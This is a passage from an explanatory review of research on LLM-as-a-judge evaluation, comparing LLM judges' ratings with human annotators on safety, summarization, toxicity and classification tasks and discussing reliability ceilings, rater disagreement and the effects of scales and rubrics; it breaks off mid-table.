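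The researchers used 56 queries about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects, and 300 that asked for advice or a decision in a regulated field, such as whether someone should get a loan. GPT-4o-mini answered all of them, and Google Translate put the queries and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six LLM judges then answered yes or no on six criteria: whether the response refused the request, was safe, was helpful, gave an explanation, gave enough warnings and was culturally sensitive. The judges were Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Cohere's Command A, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

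These are the results for agreement among the six judges on the English texts. Overlap is the study's term for percentage agreement.

| Criterion | Violence, overlap | Violence, alpha | Advice, overlap | Advice, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 95.5% | 0.90 | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Helpfulness | 90.2% | 0.78 | 90.1% | 0.19 |
| Safety | 92.0% | 0.60 | 73.8% | −0.04 |
| Warnings | 80.6% | 0.52 | 82.2% | 0.13 |
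| Explanation | 77.2% | 0.52 | 77.1% | 0.54 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 53.8% | 0.03 | 85.4% | 0.19 |

All six criteria used the same yes-or-no scale, yet alpha ranged from slightly below zero to 0.90. The judges agreed on whether a response to a violent query was safe, but on regulated advice their safety verdicts agreed no better than chance. This was true in all six languages, with alphas between −0.04 and −0.01. (The French and Farsi results for advice are identical to the last digit, which is probably a copying error.)

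Much of the disagreement about advice came from Haiku. It labeled most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. On average, its safety verdicts matched another judge's only 45% of the time. The other five judges matched each other about 93% of the time, as calculated from the published averages. Their kappa was still only about 0.07, because they called nearly everything safe and rarely agreed on the exceptions.

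Haiku may also have followed the rubric most closely of the six judges. The prompt's definition of unsafe content included "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences", which, read literally, covers many of the responses. A majority vote would have overruled Haiku, and a developer who saw only the vote would not have learned that the rubric was ambiguous.

The better results for violence are less informative than the ratings of the queries themselves. GPT-4o-mini mostly answered the violence queries with refusals or standard disclaimers, so the judges were often agreeing that a refusal was safe, whereas the queries did contain overt harm. Every judge labeled fewer than 10% of the English violence queries benign. For the advice queries, that share ranged from 13% with Gemma to 81% with Llama.

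### Near-perfect overlap with an alpha of zero

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also checked whether each judge gave the same verdict on a response in all six languages. These are some of the results for regulated advice:

| Judge | Criterion | Overlap | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Refusal | 99.88% | 0.86 |
| Command A | Refusal | 99.89% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Refusal | 99.89% | 0.00 |
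| Command A | Safety | 98.67% | 0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Safety | 80.04% | 0.58 |

On refusal, Gemini and Command A had nearly the same overlap, but Gemini's alpha was 0.86 and Command A's was 0.00. Each judge gave about 1,800 verdicts, covering 300 responses in six languages. Command A's figures would result if it had reported a refusal exactly once, for one response in one language. Gemini's would fit one such verdict plus a single response that it called a refusal in all six languages. The difference in alpha could therefore come from six verdicts.

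The researchers attribute such high overlap to the frequency of the labels, not to reliability. But a stray verdict among 1,800 isn't evidence of an unreliable judge either. The advice responses contained almost no refusals, so they were a poor test of whether a judge recognizes one. On the violence queries, where refusals were common, every judge's alpha across languages was between 0.86 and 0.99.

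The safety rows show that a more consistent judge can have lower overlap. Command A changed its verdict between languages far less often than Haiku, but Haiku used both labels often enough for its pattern of verdicts to be clearly better than chance.

In another test, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each English advice response in ten ways, for example more formally or in one or two sentences. The judges' alphas across these versions were 0.63 to 0.82 for refusal but only 0.24 to 0.47 for explanation. The study treats the versions as equivalent in meaning, but a two-sentence version may have lost its explanation, and a more cautious version may contain something that counts as a warning. Some changes in the ratings may therefore be correct. The alphas for safety, between 0.08 and 0.65, are harder to explain this way, although a more enthusiastic recommendation to lend someone money could reasonably seem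 less safe.

### Disagreement among people

People disagree about harm as well as style. To study this, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 raters in the United States judge all of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers then removed careless raters, which left 104, far more than the three to five that most annotation projects use.

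The raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political opinions and breaches of content policy. Latino raters agreed with each other significantly more than other demographic groups did on a standard reliability measure, but white raters agreed most when agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

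Aroyo and colleagues argue that researchers should keep such differences in the data instead of reducing them to a single correct label. The differences are easy to miss with the usual small panel. Suppose 60% of a population considers a reply unsafe. A majority vote of three randomly chosen people would label it unsafe about 65% of the time, and two such panels would disagree nearly half the time. An LLM judge could therefore appear to be wrong about this reply only because of who was on the panel.

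*RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2025) introduced a multilingual collection of toxic prompts and tested ten language models as judges on it. The models' accuracy was usually acceptable, but they agreed poorly with people on a prompt's overall toxicity. They had particular trouble with harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions and bias.

*XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) used this collection in 38 language and country versions, with three local annotators for each. The median local rating of toxicity differed from the English one for 54% of the translated texts. This includes differences of a single step on the scale, and with only three annotators, some of these differences must be noise. Across all eight harm categories, including toxicity, 22% of the labels differed, which implies about 17% for the seven narrower categories if each covers the same texts. Narrower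 questions may be easier to agree on, but most texts probably also contain no self-harm or sexual content, which would again make agreement easy.

The same study tested 11 recent models that return a probability for each possible label. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting how often each label occurs in that language. On the toxicity collection, the best model scored 0.07 and seven of the 11 scored below zero. This is a hard test because the models weren't given the local label frequencies, and a model that is too strict can score below zero even if it ranks the texts sensibly. Still, the models of 2026 evidently could not predict local opinion about toxicity precisely.

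Agreement across languages is much higher when the question is whether a model did something specific. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) asked models to write articles about false claims in eight languages, and native speakers recorded whether each model complied or refused. On a first sample of 100 responses, the annotators agreed 97% of the time. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, used as judges, matched the human labels about 90% of the time, but agreement was lower and more variable in Igbo.

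Even this is less close than it sounds, because the judges' error rate was more than three times the rate at which people disagreed. The models also complied with most requests, and in some languages with nearly all of them, so a judge that always answered "complied" would have scored well. Khan and colleagues don't report a chance-corrected figure for the judges.

### Safety judgments that resemble judgments of quality

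Raters can judge whether a model refused, or whether it gave instructions for an attack, mostly from words in the text. In the physical harm rubric in *Chain of Risk*, for example, a detailed description of a harmful act scores 3, and step-by-step instructions score 4. Raters therefore know what to look for, though they may still disagree about borderline cases.

Judging misinformation is closer to judging hallucination without a source, since the text alone doesn't show that a claim is false. In Khan and colleagues' study, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged only 43% of the English requests for articles about false claims. Some of these requests, such as one about falling numbers of full-time jobs, didn't fit any of the classifier's harm categories. A rater would need to know the employment figures to object to that request.

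Cultural sensitivity is most like linguistic acceptability, because it depends on what people in a particular community consider appropriate. On the violence queries, Vishnubhotla and colleagues' six judges agreed about it no better than chance, with alphas between −0.04 and 0.03 in every language. Llama's own ratings, however, were very consistent across languages, at 0.80. The judges seem to have interpreted the criterion differently. The researchers found from Gemini's explanations that it sometimes looked for any mention of the local culture and sometimes for signs of stereotyping. Many responses to these queries were refusals, and it isn't clear whether a bare refusal is culturally sensitive, insensitive or neither.

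Whether advice is safe can be equally hard to judge, because the problem is often something missing, such as a disclaimer, and a rater first has to decide that the response needed it. In one of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' examples, a user described the finances of a single mother in Nairobi and asked for her likely credit score. GPT-4o-mini replied with one sentence giving a range of 700 to 750. Gemini judged the English reply safe because it contained nothing harmful, but judged the Hindi translation unsafe because it gave a definite answer in a regulated field with no explanation or disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the second verdict. More generally, the researchers found that Gemini was better at noticing appropriate content than at noticing what was missing.

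## Which people the judge is compared with

SummEval, a collection of news summaries used in several of the studies above, has ratings from two separate groups of people. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) gathered 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems for 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, consistency (whether it matches the facts in the article) and relevance (whether it picks out the important points). The correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. *HaRiM+* (2022) plotted the same ratings, also found no visible relationship, and relied on the experts' ratings, as other work on SummEval has done.

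### One judge and two panels

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had one LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, score all 1,600 summaries, and compared its scores with each group's average. These are the Pearson correlations:

| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.568 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
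| Consistency | 0.605 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Fluency | 0.433 | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| Relevance | 0.594 | 0.073 | 0.072 |

The judge's correlation with the experts differed by 0.17 between its best and worst criteria. Replacing the experts with the crowdworkers lowered the correlation by 0.41 to 0.58, so the choice of annotators affected the results far more than the choice of criterion. Fluency was clearly the judge's weakest criterion when compared with the experts, but the judge agreed very little with the crowdworkers on any of the four criteria.

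Some examples from Fabbri and colleagues show how the experts' scores differed from the crowdworkers'. One summary, about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, contained the words "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and the crowdworkers 2.8. A clean summary of the same story got 5.0 from the experts on every criterion, but 3.4 to 3.8 from the crowdworkers. Another summary, about a footballer, ended by inviting readers to click for more news. The experts gave it 2.3 for relevance and the crowdworkers 4.4.

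### Noise, length and a weak judge

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the scores from SummEval's crowdworkers, who agreed with each other quite well. Each one's scores correlated with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63, which random clicking could not produce. Crowdworkers are sometimes careless, though. In a qualifying test for *LongEval* (2023), they had to spot errors that the researchers had put into summaries. They were right only 62% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15, while freelance writers were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

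Fabbri and colleagues suspected a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a text influences every score. Narayanan found some evidence of one, since the crowdworkers' scores on different criteria resembled each other more than the experts' did. But if the crowdworkers had simply rated overall quality, their overall averages should have matched the experts', and the two correlated at only 0.07. The crowdworkers weren't rewarding length either, since their scores correlated with summary length at 0.09 or less on every criterion.

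Using a stronger judge doesn't close the gap. Narayanan tested six versions of Qwen2.5, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, with a dip in between, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The average of the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did, so even a judge that reproduced the experts' ratings perfectly would have agreed poorly with the crowdworkers.

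Narayanan also calculated how much of the variation in scores depended on which system had written the summary. For the experts, this share was 18% to 34%, depending on the criterion. For the crowdworkers, it was about 1%, which is what chance would produce. The article being summarized explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, compared with about 6% by chance. Narayanan concludes that the crowdworkers were responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common.

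That can only be a small part of the answer. About 83% of the variation in the crowdworkers' average scores was consistent across crowdworkers, and the article accounts for little of it. They must have agreed mostly about individual summaries, yet their scores bore almost no relation to the experts' opinion, the system or the length. A clerical error could produce the same pattern. If the crowdworkers' scores had been attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the five scores for each summary would have stayed together, so the crowdworkers would still appear to agree. Differences between articles would also survive, but any link to the experts or the systems would disappear. Narayanan reports no sign of such a mix-up, but these checks couldn't have detected one. Having new crowdworkers rate a few dozen of the summaries would show whether one occurred.

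The panels also followed different procedures. The crowdworkers rated once, anonymously, while the experts rated twice and could see each other's first scores the second time. The experts' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. These data can't show whether the two groups differed because of expertise or procedure.

### Evidence from other human panels

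Narayanan's result comes from one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template, which differed from the instructions the annotators had read. The test is hard to repeat elsewhere because few datasets have two identifiable groups rate the same texts and keep their scores separate. Of the 13 resources Narayanan audited, only SummEval allowed the full comparison. In machine translation, Freitag and colleagues had already found in 2021 that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked translation systems quite differently.

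Two panels can disagree even when researchers try to make them identical. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examined three published human evaluations, each of which two other teams had repeated under closely matched conditions. In all three cases, one team confirmed the original result and the other contradicted it. In the evaluation of basketball game summaries, one repeat ranked a simple template system best, while the original study and the other repeat ranked it worst.

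Groups of LLM judges agreed with the original study and the team that had confirmed it. For meeting summaries, their correlations were around 0.9 or higher with those two evaluations but close to zero with the third. Huidrom and Belz suggest using LLM judges this way to decide which of two conflicting human results is more believable.

This is reasonable as a tiebreaker, but these correlations compare averages for a handful of systems (only three in one case), so high values can easily occur by chance. It would also be circular to use LLM judges to choose the more trustworthy panel and then cite their agreement with that panel as evidence that the judges work.

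### Reliability and the ceiling it sets

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of ratings that would recur with other raters of the same kind. The rest is noise. Researchers can estimate the reliability of a single rater, R₁, from the correlation between two raters' scores. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

R_k = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

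For the experts' relevance scores in SummEval, R₁ is 0.453. With three experts,

R₃ = (3 × 0.453) / (1 + 2 × 0.453) = 1.359 / 1.906 = 0.713

The reliability of the experts' average rating limits how well any judge can correlate with it. A judge can't predict the noise in the experts' ratings, so at best it matches the rest, which correlates with their average at the square root of the reliability, about 0.845 here. The limit would be 0.67 with only one expert and about 0.94 with ten.

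Dividing the judge's correlation by the ceiling estimates what it would be if the experts' ratings had no noise.

| Criterion | Reliability of one expert | Reliability of three | Ceiling | Judge and experts | Corrected for noise (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.559 | 0.792 | 0.890 | 0.568 | 0.64 |
| Consistency | 0.900 | 0.964 | 0.982 | 0.605 | 0.62 |
| Fluency | 0.727 | 0.889 | 0.943 | 0.433 | 0.46 |
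| Relevance | 0.453 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.594 | 0.70 |

Consistency had the highest raw correlation, but only because the experts agreed on it so well. After the correction, relevance is highest and consistency is third. Fluency is still last by a wide margin. The experts agreed well on fluency, so disagreement among them can't explain why the judge did poorly.

These ceilings may be slightly too low. One expert's relevance scores correlated with the average of the other two at 0.595, higher than the roughly 0.53 expected from an R₁ of 0.453. The judge's correlation on relevance was almost the same, at 0.594, but it was measured against the average of all three experts, which is an easier target. Mukherjee and colleagues removed this advantage by setting one rater aside.

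### Reliable ratings of the wrong thing

The crowdworkers' ratings pass this test easily. On relevance, the reliability of their average is 0.822 and the ceiling is 0.907, both higher than the experts'. Correcting for noise raises the judge's correlation with their ratings only from 0.073 to 0.08. A researcher with only the crowdworkers' ratings would conclude that the panel was reliable and that the judge was useless.

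Reliability measures whether annotators share a standard, but the standard may be the wrong one. Suppose five annotators all give the library summary a low score for fluency because it has the wrong month for the reopening. Their reliability is high because they agree perfectly, but they have rated accuracy instead of fluency. An LLM judge that followed the rubric and considered only the language would give the summary a high score and appear to be wrong. Adding more annotators who made the same mistake would raise the reliability further.

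Narayanan suggests checking whether the ratings distinguish the things the study compares. If a study ranks summarization systems but the ratings hardly differ between them, the ratings are no use as a target for the judge. Passing this check doesn't prove that the annotators rated the right property. If the systems differ in both accuracy and fluency, annotators asked to rate one may have rated the other.

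### Disagreement as error and as information

The ceiling calculation treats all disagreement between raters as error. It assumes that every text has a correct score, that raters score too high or too low, and that averaging their scores gives a closer estimate. This makes sense when a tired annotator overlooks a wrong date.

Disagreement between annotators can be information about the text or the raters. Two people may differ on whether a reply is too formal because they expect different things from a chatbot, and people from different groups can disagree about what is harmful. Averaging their scores can then produce a score that reflects nobody's opinion.

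Disagreement caused by mistakes calls for a different remedy than disagreement caused by real differences of opinion, so it helps to tell them apart. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation* that random errors don't recur when people repeat a task. If the same annotators rated the same texts again a few weeks later, those who had made mistakes would often change their scores, while those with a real difference of opinion would mostly keep them. Few datasets include such repeated ratings.

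### Where the experts agree and where they don't

Elangovan and colleagues sorted SummEval's summaries by how much the three experts agreed on each one. The table gives their results for Mistral Large 2 as the judge. Each figure for the judge compares the model's median score over repeated runs with the experts' median.

| Criterion | Experts' scores | Share of summaries | Alpha, experts | Alpha, judge and experts | Spearman, judge and experts |
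|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | All summaries | 100% | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Coherence | All three the same | 12% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Coherence | All three different | 21% | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | All summaries | 100% | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Relevance | All three the same | 14% | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Relevance | All three different | 19% | −0.09 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Over all summaries, the judge seems to agree with the experts nearly as well as they agree with each other. Its much larger apparent advantage on summaries that the experts all scored differently isn't informative, because sorting the summaries by agreement guarantees that the experts' alpha will be 1.00 in one group and low in the other. In a simulation, Elangovan and colleagues found that random labels could appear to match people better than people matched each other, as long as people disagreed about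 enough of the items. If two people give different labels, a third rater matches either one of them or neither, so the third rater can't match them less often than they matched each other.

The judge's results on the unanimous summaries are more useful because the experts' opinion of these summaries is clear. Its alpha there was only 0.35 for coherence and 0.43 for relevance, partly because the experts agreed most often at the ends of the scale, which the judge rarely used. For coherence, it never gave a 1 and almost never a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. The judge ranked the unanimous summaries fairly well, even though it gave many of them the wrong score. For relevance, its Spearman correlation with the experts, which depends only on ranking, was 0.71 on these summaries and 0.42 on the disputed ones.

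The same method works for questions with definite answers. In MNLI, five people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet's alpha with the majority was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among the people. But on the 58% of items where all five people agreed, Claude gave a different answer 11% of the time. Those are probably real mistakes, which can't be seen from the overall alpha.

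For criteria that depend on taste, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing the whole spread of scores. They group the texts by the human median, r, and compare the distribution of human scores in each group with the distribution of the judge's scores:

JS_b = Σ (n_r / n) × JS(P_r^human, P_r^judge)

Here n_r is the number of texts in the group and n is the total. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no score in common. If people gave a group of texts a mixture of 3s and 4s, a judge does well by giving the group a similar mixture, even if it gives the 3s and 4s to the wrong texts. The researchers therefore recommend this measure only as a supplement.

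### Raters who would accept either answer

A single rater can also accept more than one answer as correct, because the text lacks context or the criterion is vague. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most studies make raters choose one answer anyway, which hides their doubt.

Suppose two groups of people decide whether a comment is toxic, and those who would accept either answer split evenly when they have to choose one.

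| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept only "toxic" | 40% | 55% |
| Would accept only "not toxic" | 30% | 45% |
| Would accept either | 30% | 0% |
| Choose "toxic" when they must pick one | 55% | 55% |
| Would accept "toxic" | 70% | 55% |

The groups make identical forced choices, although their opinions differ. An LLM judge that shared Group A's opinions exactly but always chose "toxic" when in doubt would choose "toxic" 70% of the time over many runs, and so appear to disagree with Group A. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal which answers raters would have accepted unless the instructions specify what to do when in doubt, for example by offering a clearly defined "maybe".

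Guerdan and colleagues asked each LLM judge both for a single answer and for every answer it considered reasonable, and found that judges differed widely in how they handled doubt. On fluency in SummEval, the probability that a judge who chose the negative answer would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. On a toxicity task, Mistral Small was the best judge when compared with the answers that raters would accept, but the second worst when compared with the raters' forced choices. Across 11 tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by its forced-choice agreement could lead to results up to 31% worse than choosing it by their method.

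The human data in this comparison are partly hypothetical. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers assumed a range of rates, taken from the LLM judges, at which people would also have accepted the other answer. The experiments therefore show how far a ranking of judges could go wrong, but not how often it does. Even when the researchers assumed that people would have accepted only the answer they gave, one forced-choice measure on fluency picked a judge whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by an extra 28 percentage points.

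### Nine annotators who almost always agree

When human annotators hardly disagree with each other, their disagreement can't explain a judge's low agreement with them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people rated 300 answers from 0 to 100. On average, two annotators' scores correlated at 0.967. The reliability of the nine-person average was 0.996, so the ceiling on a judge's correlation with that average is 0.998.

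Two small LLM judges that ran on a local computer correlated only weakly with the human average, Llama-3-8B at 0.275 and Qwen2.5-7B at 0.340. They also scored the answers too high, by an average of 23 and 10 points respectively. Both were very consistent, giving 97% and 92% of the answers the same score all three times.

Agreement was highest on factual questions (0.59 for Llama and 0.68 for Qwen) and low on writing tasks (0.16 and 0.13). On mathematics, it was 0.03 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. These figures are rough because each category had only 60 answers.

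Tiwari's result is weak evidence about stronger judges. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and both judges date from 2024. The agreement among the annotators is also surprisingly high. In SummEval, the reliability of a single expert was between 0.45 and 0.90, even after the experts had seen each other's scores. Tiwari's annotators may have agreed because many of GPT-2's answers were obviously bad, but Tiwari doesn't describe how the annotators were recruited or trained, so it is hard to know how closely another panel would agree.

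### A blind comparison of people and models

Even when people agree, an independent expert may think they are wrong. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tested this on 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. Three trained people and five LLMs labeled each message with any of 72 codes, such as "Grading" or "Unit Planning". Researchers usually validate this kind of classification as they do scoring, by comparing the model with people.

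The study measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of codes that both raters chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one rater chooses "Grading" and "Unit Planning" and another chooses only "Grading", their similarity is 0.5. The average was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and an LLM, so the LLMs did much worse by the usual standard.

An education researcher who hadn't taken part in the labeling then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 comparisons between a person and an LLM that produced a clear preference, the researcher chose the person's codes 265 times and the LLM's 250 times, a difference well within chance. The researcher preferred Claude Opus 4.8's codes to the human coders' in 59% of cases, but Claude Haiku 4.5's in only 37%.

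On some codes, the human coders seem to have overlooked the same things. They agreed fairly well on when to use "ELA Skills Development", a code for English language arts, with a similarity of 0.48. But when only the LLMs or only the human coders had applied it, the expert endorsed 61% of the LLMs' uses and 30% of the humans'. The researchers think the coders had agreed on too narrow a reading of the code. The human coders did better on "Tiered Scaffolding", which often requires working out what a teacher intends. The expert endorsed 86% of their uses and 27% of the LLMs'.

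The figures for single codes usually rest on fewer than about 20 comparisons, and they depend on one expert's opinion. Most of the LLMs also applied more codes per message than people did, so an expert who liked thorough labeling would have tended to favor them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the human coders. Without a second expert rating the same pairs, there is no way to estimate how reliable the expert's preferences are.

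## Scales, instructions, comparisons and checklists

How closely an LLM judge and human annotators agree on the same texts can depend on the rating form. The form may use a score out of 5 or out of 100, define the criterion or only name it, and show one text or two. Researchers have tested several of these choices separately. Their effects tend to be smaller than the differences in agreement between criteria, and some shrink further after a correction for chance agreement or for how the researchers picked the texts.

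### The range of the scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the range of a scale matters. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six datasets, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. For example, they scored pairs of sentences from STS-B for similarity in meaning and texts from ToxiGen for toxicity.

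The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_error)

V_raters is the variation due to some raters scoring consistently higher than others, and V_error is the remaining variation. ICC therefore falls when a judge consistently scores too high, while Pearson correlation does not change. The table compares the average score of the six judges with the average score of the 12 people. The last column gives the average gap between the two as a share of the scale.

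| Items | ICC, 0 to 5 | ICC, 0 to 10 | ICC, 0 to 100 | Average gap, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 11.1% |
| STS-B (similar meaning) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 10.2% |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 9.5% |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 13.0% |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 | 10.0% |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 | 15.7% |
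| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 | 8.5% |

Over all items, judges and people agreed best on the 0 to 5 scale and worst on the 0 to 10 scale. But agreement was best on the 0 to 10 scale for MT-Bench and on the 0 to 100 scale for STS-B. Mistral 7B, the weakest of the six judges, also agreed best with people on the 0 to 100 scale. With only 25 items per dataset, an ICC near 0.5 could easily be off by 0.3, so chance could explain these exceptions and many of the smaller differences within a dataset.

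Much of the weak result on the 0–10 scale comes from the six men on the human panel. The judges' ICC with the men fell from 0.839 on the 0–5 scale to 0.751 on the 0–10 scale, and the men also agreed less with one another. The judges' ICC with the six women fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. In a group of six, one or two people who use a scale unusually can produce a drop as large as the men's.

Raters could also give fractions on every scale, so 4.5 out of 5 was as precise as 9 out of 10. The study therefore tested the scale's endpoints, not how many steps it should have. Its results can't show whether Hada and colleagues' 0-to-2 scale was too short, or whether a yes-or-no question would have worked better.

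The dataset mattered much more than the scale. MT-Bench had the lowest ICC on the scale from 0 to 5 but also the smallest average gap between judges and people. ToxiGen had a larger gap and a much higher ICC. This is probably because MT-Bench's chatbot answers were all fairly similar in quality, so even small scoring errors were large compared with the real differences between them. Some of the apparent difficulty of judging open-ended quality therefore comes from the choice of texts.

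But people distinguished between these similar answers more consistently than the judges did. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the published panel figures gives an estimated reliability of about 0.43 for a single person on MT-Bench and 0.22 for a single judge. On ToxiGen, the estimate is higher for a judge (0.81) than for a person (0.63).

Li and colleagues also checked whether each judge gave the same item equivalent scores on the three scales, using 5,497 items. The average ICC across scales was 0.96 on MoralChoice but 0.74 on MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B reached only 0.48. Changing the scale may have changed how the judges applied the criterion, but their scores were also partly random because they ran at a temperature of 1. Li and colleagues give no figure for how well a judge's scores would match if it used the same scale twice.

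### How much instruction a judge needs

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues tested whether a more detailed rubric brings a judge's scores closer to the annotators' scores. They used eight datasets with 34 criteria and judges from 2024 and earlier, and gave each judge one of three prompts. The first asked only for a rating of the text's quality from 1 to 5. The second added the name of the criterion, such as "Logicality". The third defined the criterion and described what earned each score.

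As a fourth method, they used no prompt at all and measured perplexity, which is how hard a model finds a text to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p_i)

N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and p_i is the probability the model assigned to token i given all the tokens before it. A text has low perplexity when its tokens have high probabilities. Calculating perplexity requires access to these probabilities, so there are no results for the GPT models.

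These are the average Pearson correlations with human scores:

| Judge | "Quality" only | Criterion named | Full rubric | Perplexity, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |

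GPT-4 Turbo agreed with annotators almost as well when given only the criterion's name as when given the full rubric. Phi-3 did worse with the rubric, and only the two smallest models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gained much from it. The GPT-4 Turbo result is consistent with Hada and colleagues' finding in 2023 that detailed rubrics hardly changed GPT-4's agreement with annotators.

The first prompt did not specify which criterion to score, yet GPT-4 Turbo still reached a correlation of 0.414, or 88% of its best result. Most of its agreement with people on individual criteria must therefore have come from a general impression of quality. Annotators' scores on different criteria tend to rise and fall together, so a judge whose scores track overall quality will correlate with all of them. A correlation of 0.4 for coherence is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognize coherence in particular.

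Full rubrics helped most with unusual criteria. On a dataset of short stories, whose criteria included logicality, the average correlation rose from 0.19 with the first prompt to 0.27 with the criterion's name and 0.34 with the rubric. On step-by-step reasoning, it rose from 0.29 to 0.39. A model's training data probably includes many opinions about what makes writing fluent, but the word "logicality" alone doesn't show how a particular research group defined it for stories.

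Perplexity correlated with human scores at 0.51 on the group of criteria covering how a text reads, compared with 0.44 for prompting. It did better than every prompt on fluency (0.43 against 0.31 at most) and readability (0.73 against 0.34). It did worse on naturalness (0.27 against 0.47). Predictable text tends to be grammatical, but it isn't necessarily what a person would say in conversation.

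The average of 0.51 includes a suspicious result, a perfect correlation of 1.000 between perplexity and harmlessness. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that training against harmful output may explain it, but a sample of only a few texts is a more likely explanation. Perplexity can take any value while people score in whole points, so a perfect correlation over many texts would be very unlikely. With only two texts, the correlation is always exactly 1 or −1 if their scores differ.

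The advantage on fluency is easier to believe because it fits Haldar and colleagues' 2026 result. Using probes, they found that newer models held information about fluency that was missing from the models' scores. Perplexity is another way to extract such information without asking the model for a score.

Newer judges also seem to gain only a little from a rubric. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four recent open models choose between two responses using a rubric of the six criteria that best predicted the correct choice in each dataset. The judges' accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points, for instance from 70.8% to 73.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. The correct choices came partly from people and partly from other models or benchmark answers, so this is only indirect evidence about agreement with people. The experiment compared judging with and without a rubric, and did not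 vary how detailed the rubric was.

A detailed rubric like *MENLO*'s can still be useful for the annotators, even if the judge makes little use of the details. It can raise the agreement among people, and with it the highest agreement a judge could reach with them.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

The largest comparison of direct assessment with pairwise comparison is *PARIKSHA*, the source of the 2026 data on task quality. Watts and colleagues tested 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions per language (five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture). Raters chose the better answer or called a tie for 21,690 pairs of answers, and scored 2,880 single answers for linguistic acceptability, task quality and hallucination. Three people judged every item, for a total of about 90,000 human evaluations, and GPT-4 judged every item once.

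| Questions | Pairwise, people | Pairwise, GPT-4 and people | Direct, people | Direct, GPT-4 and people |
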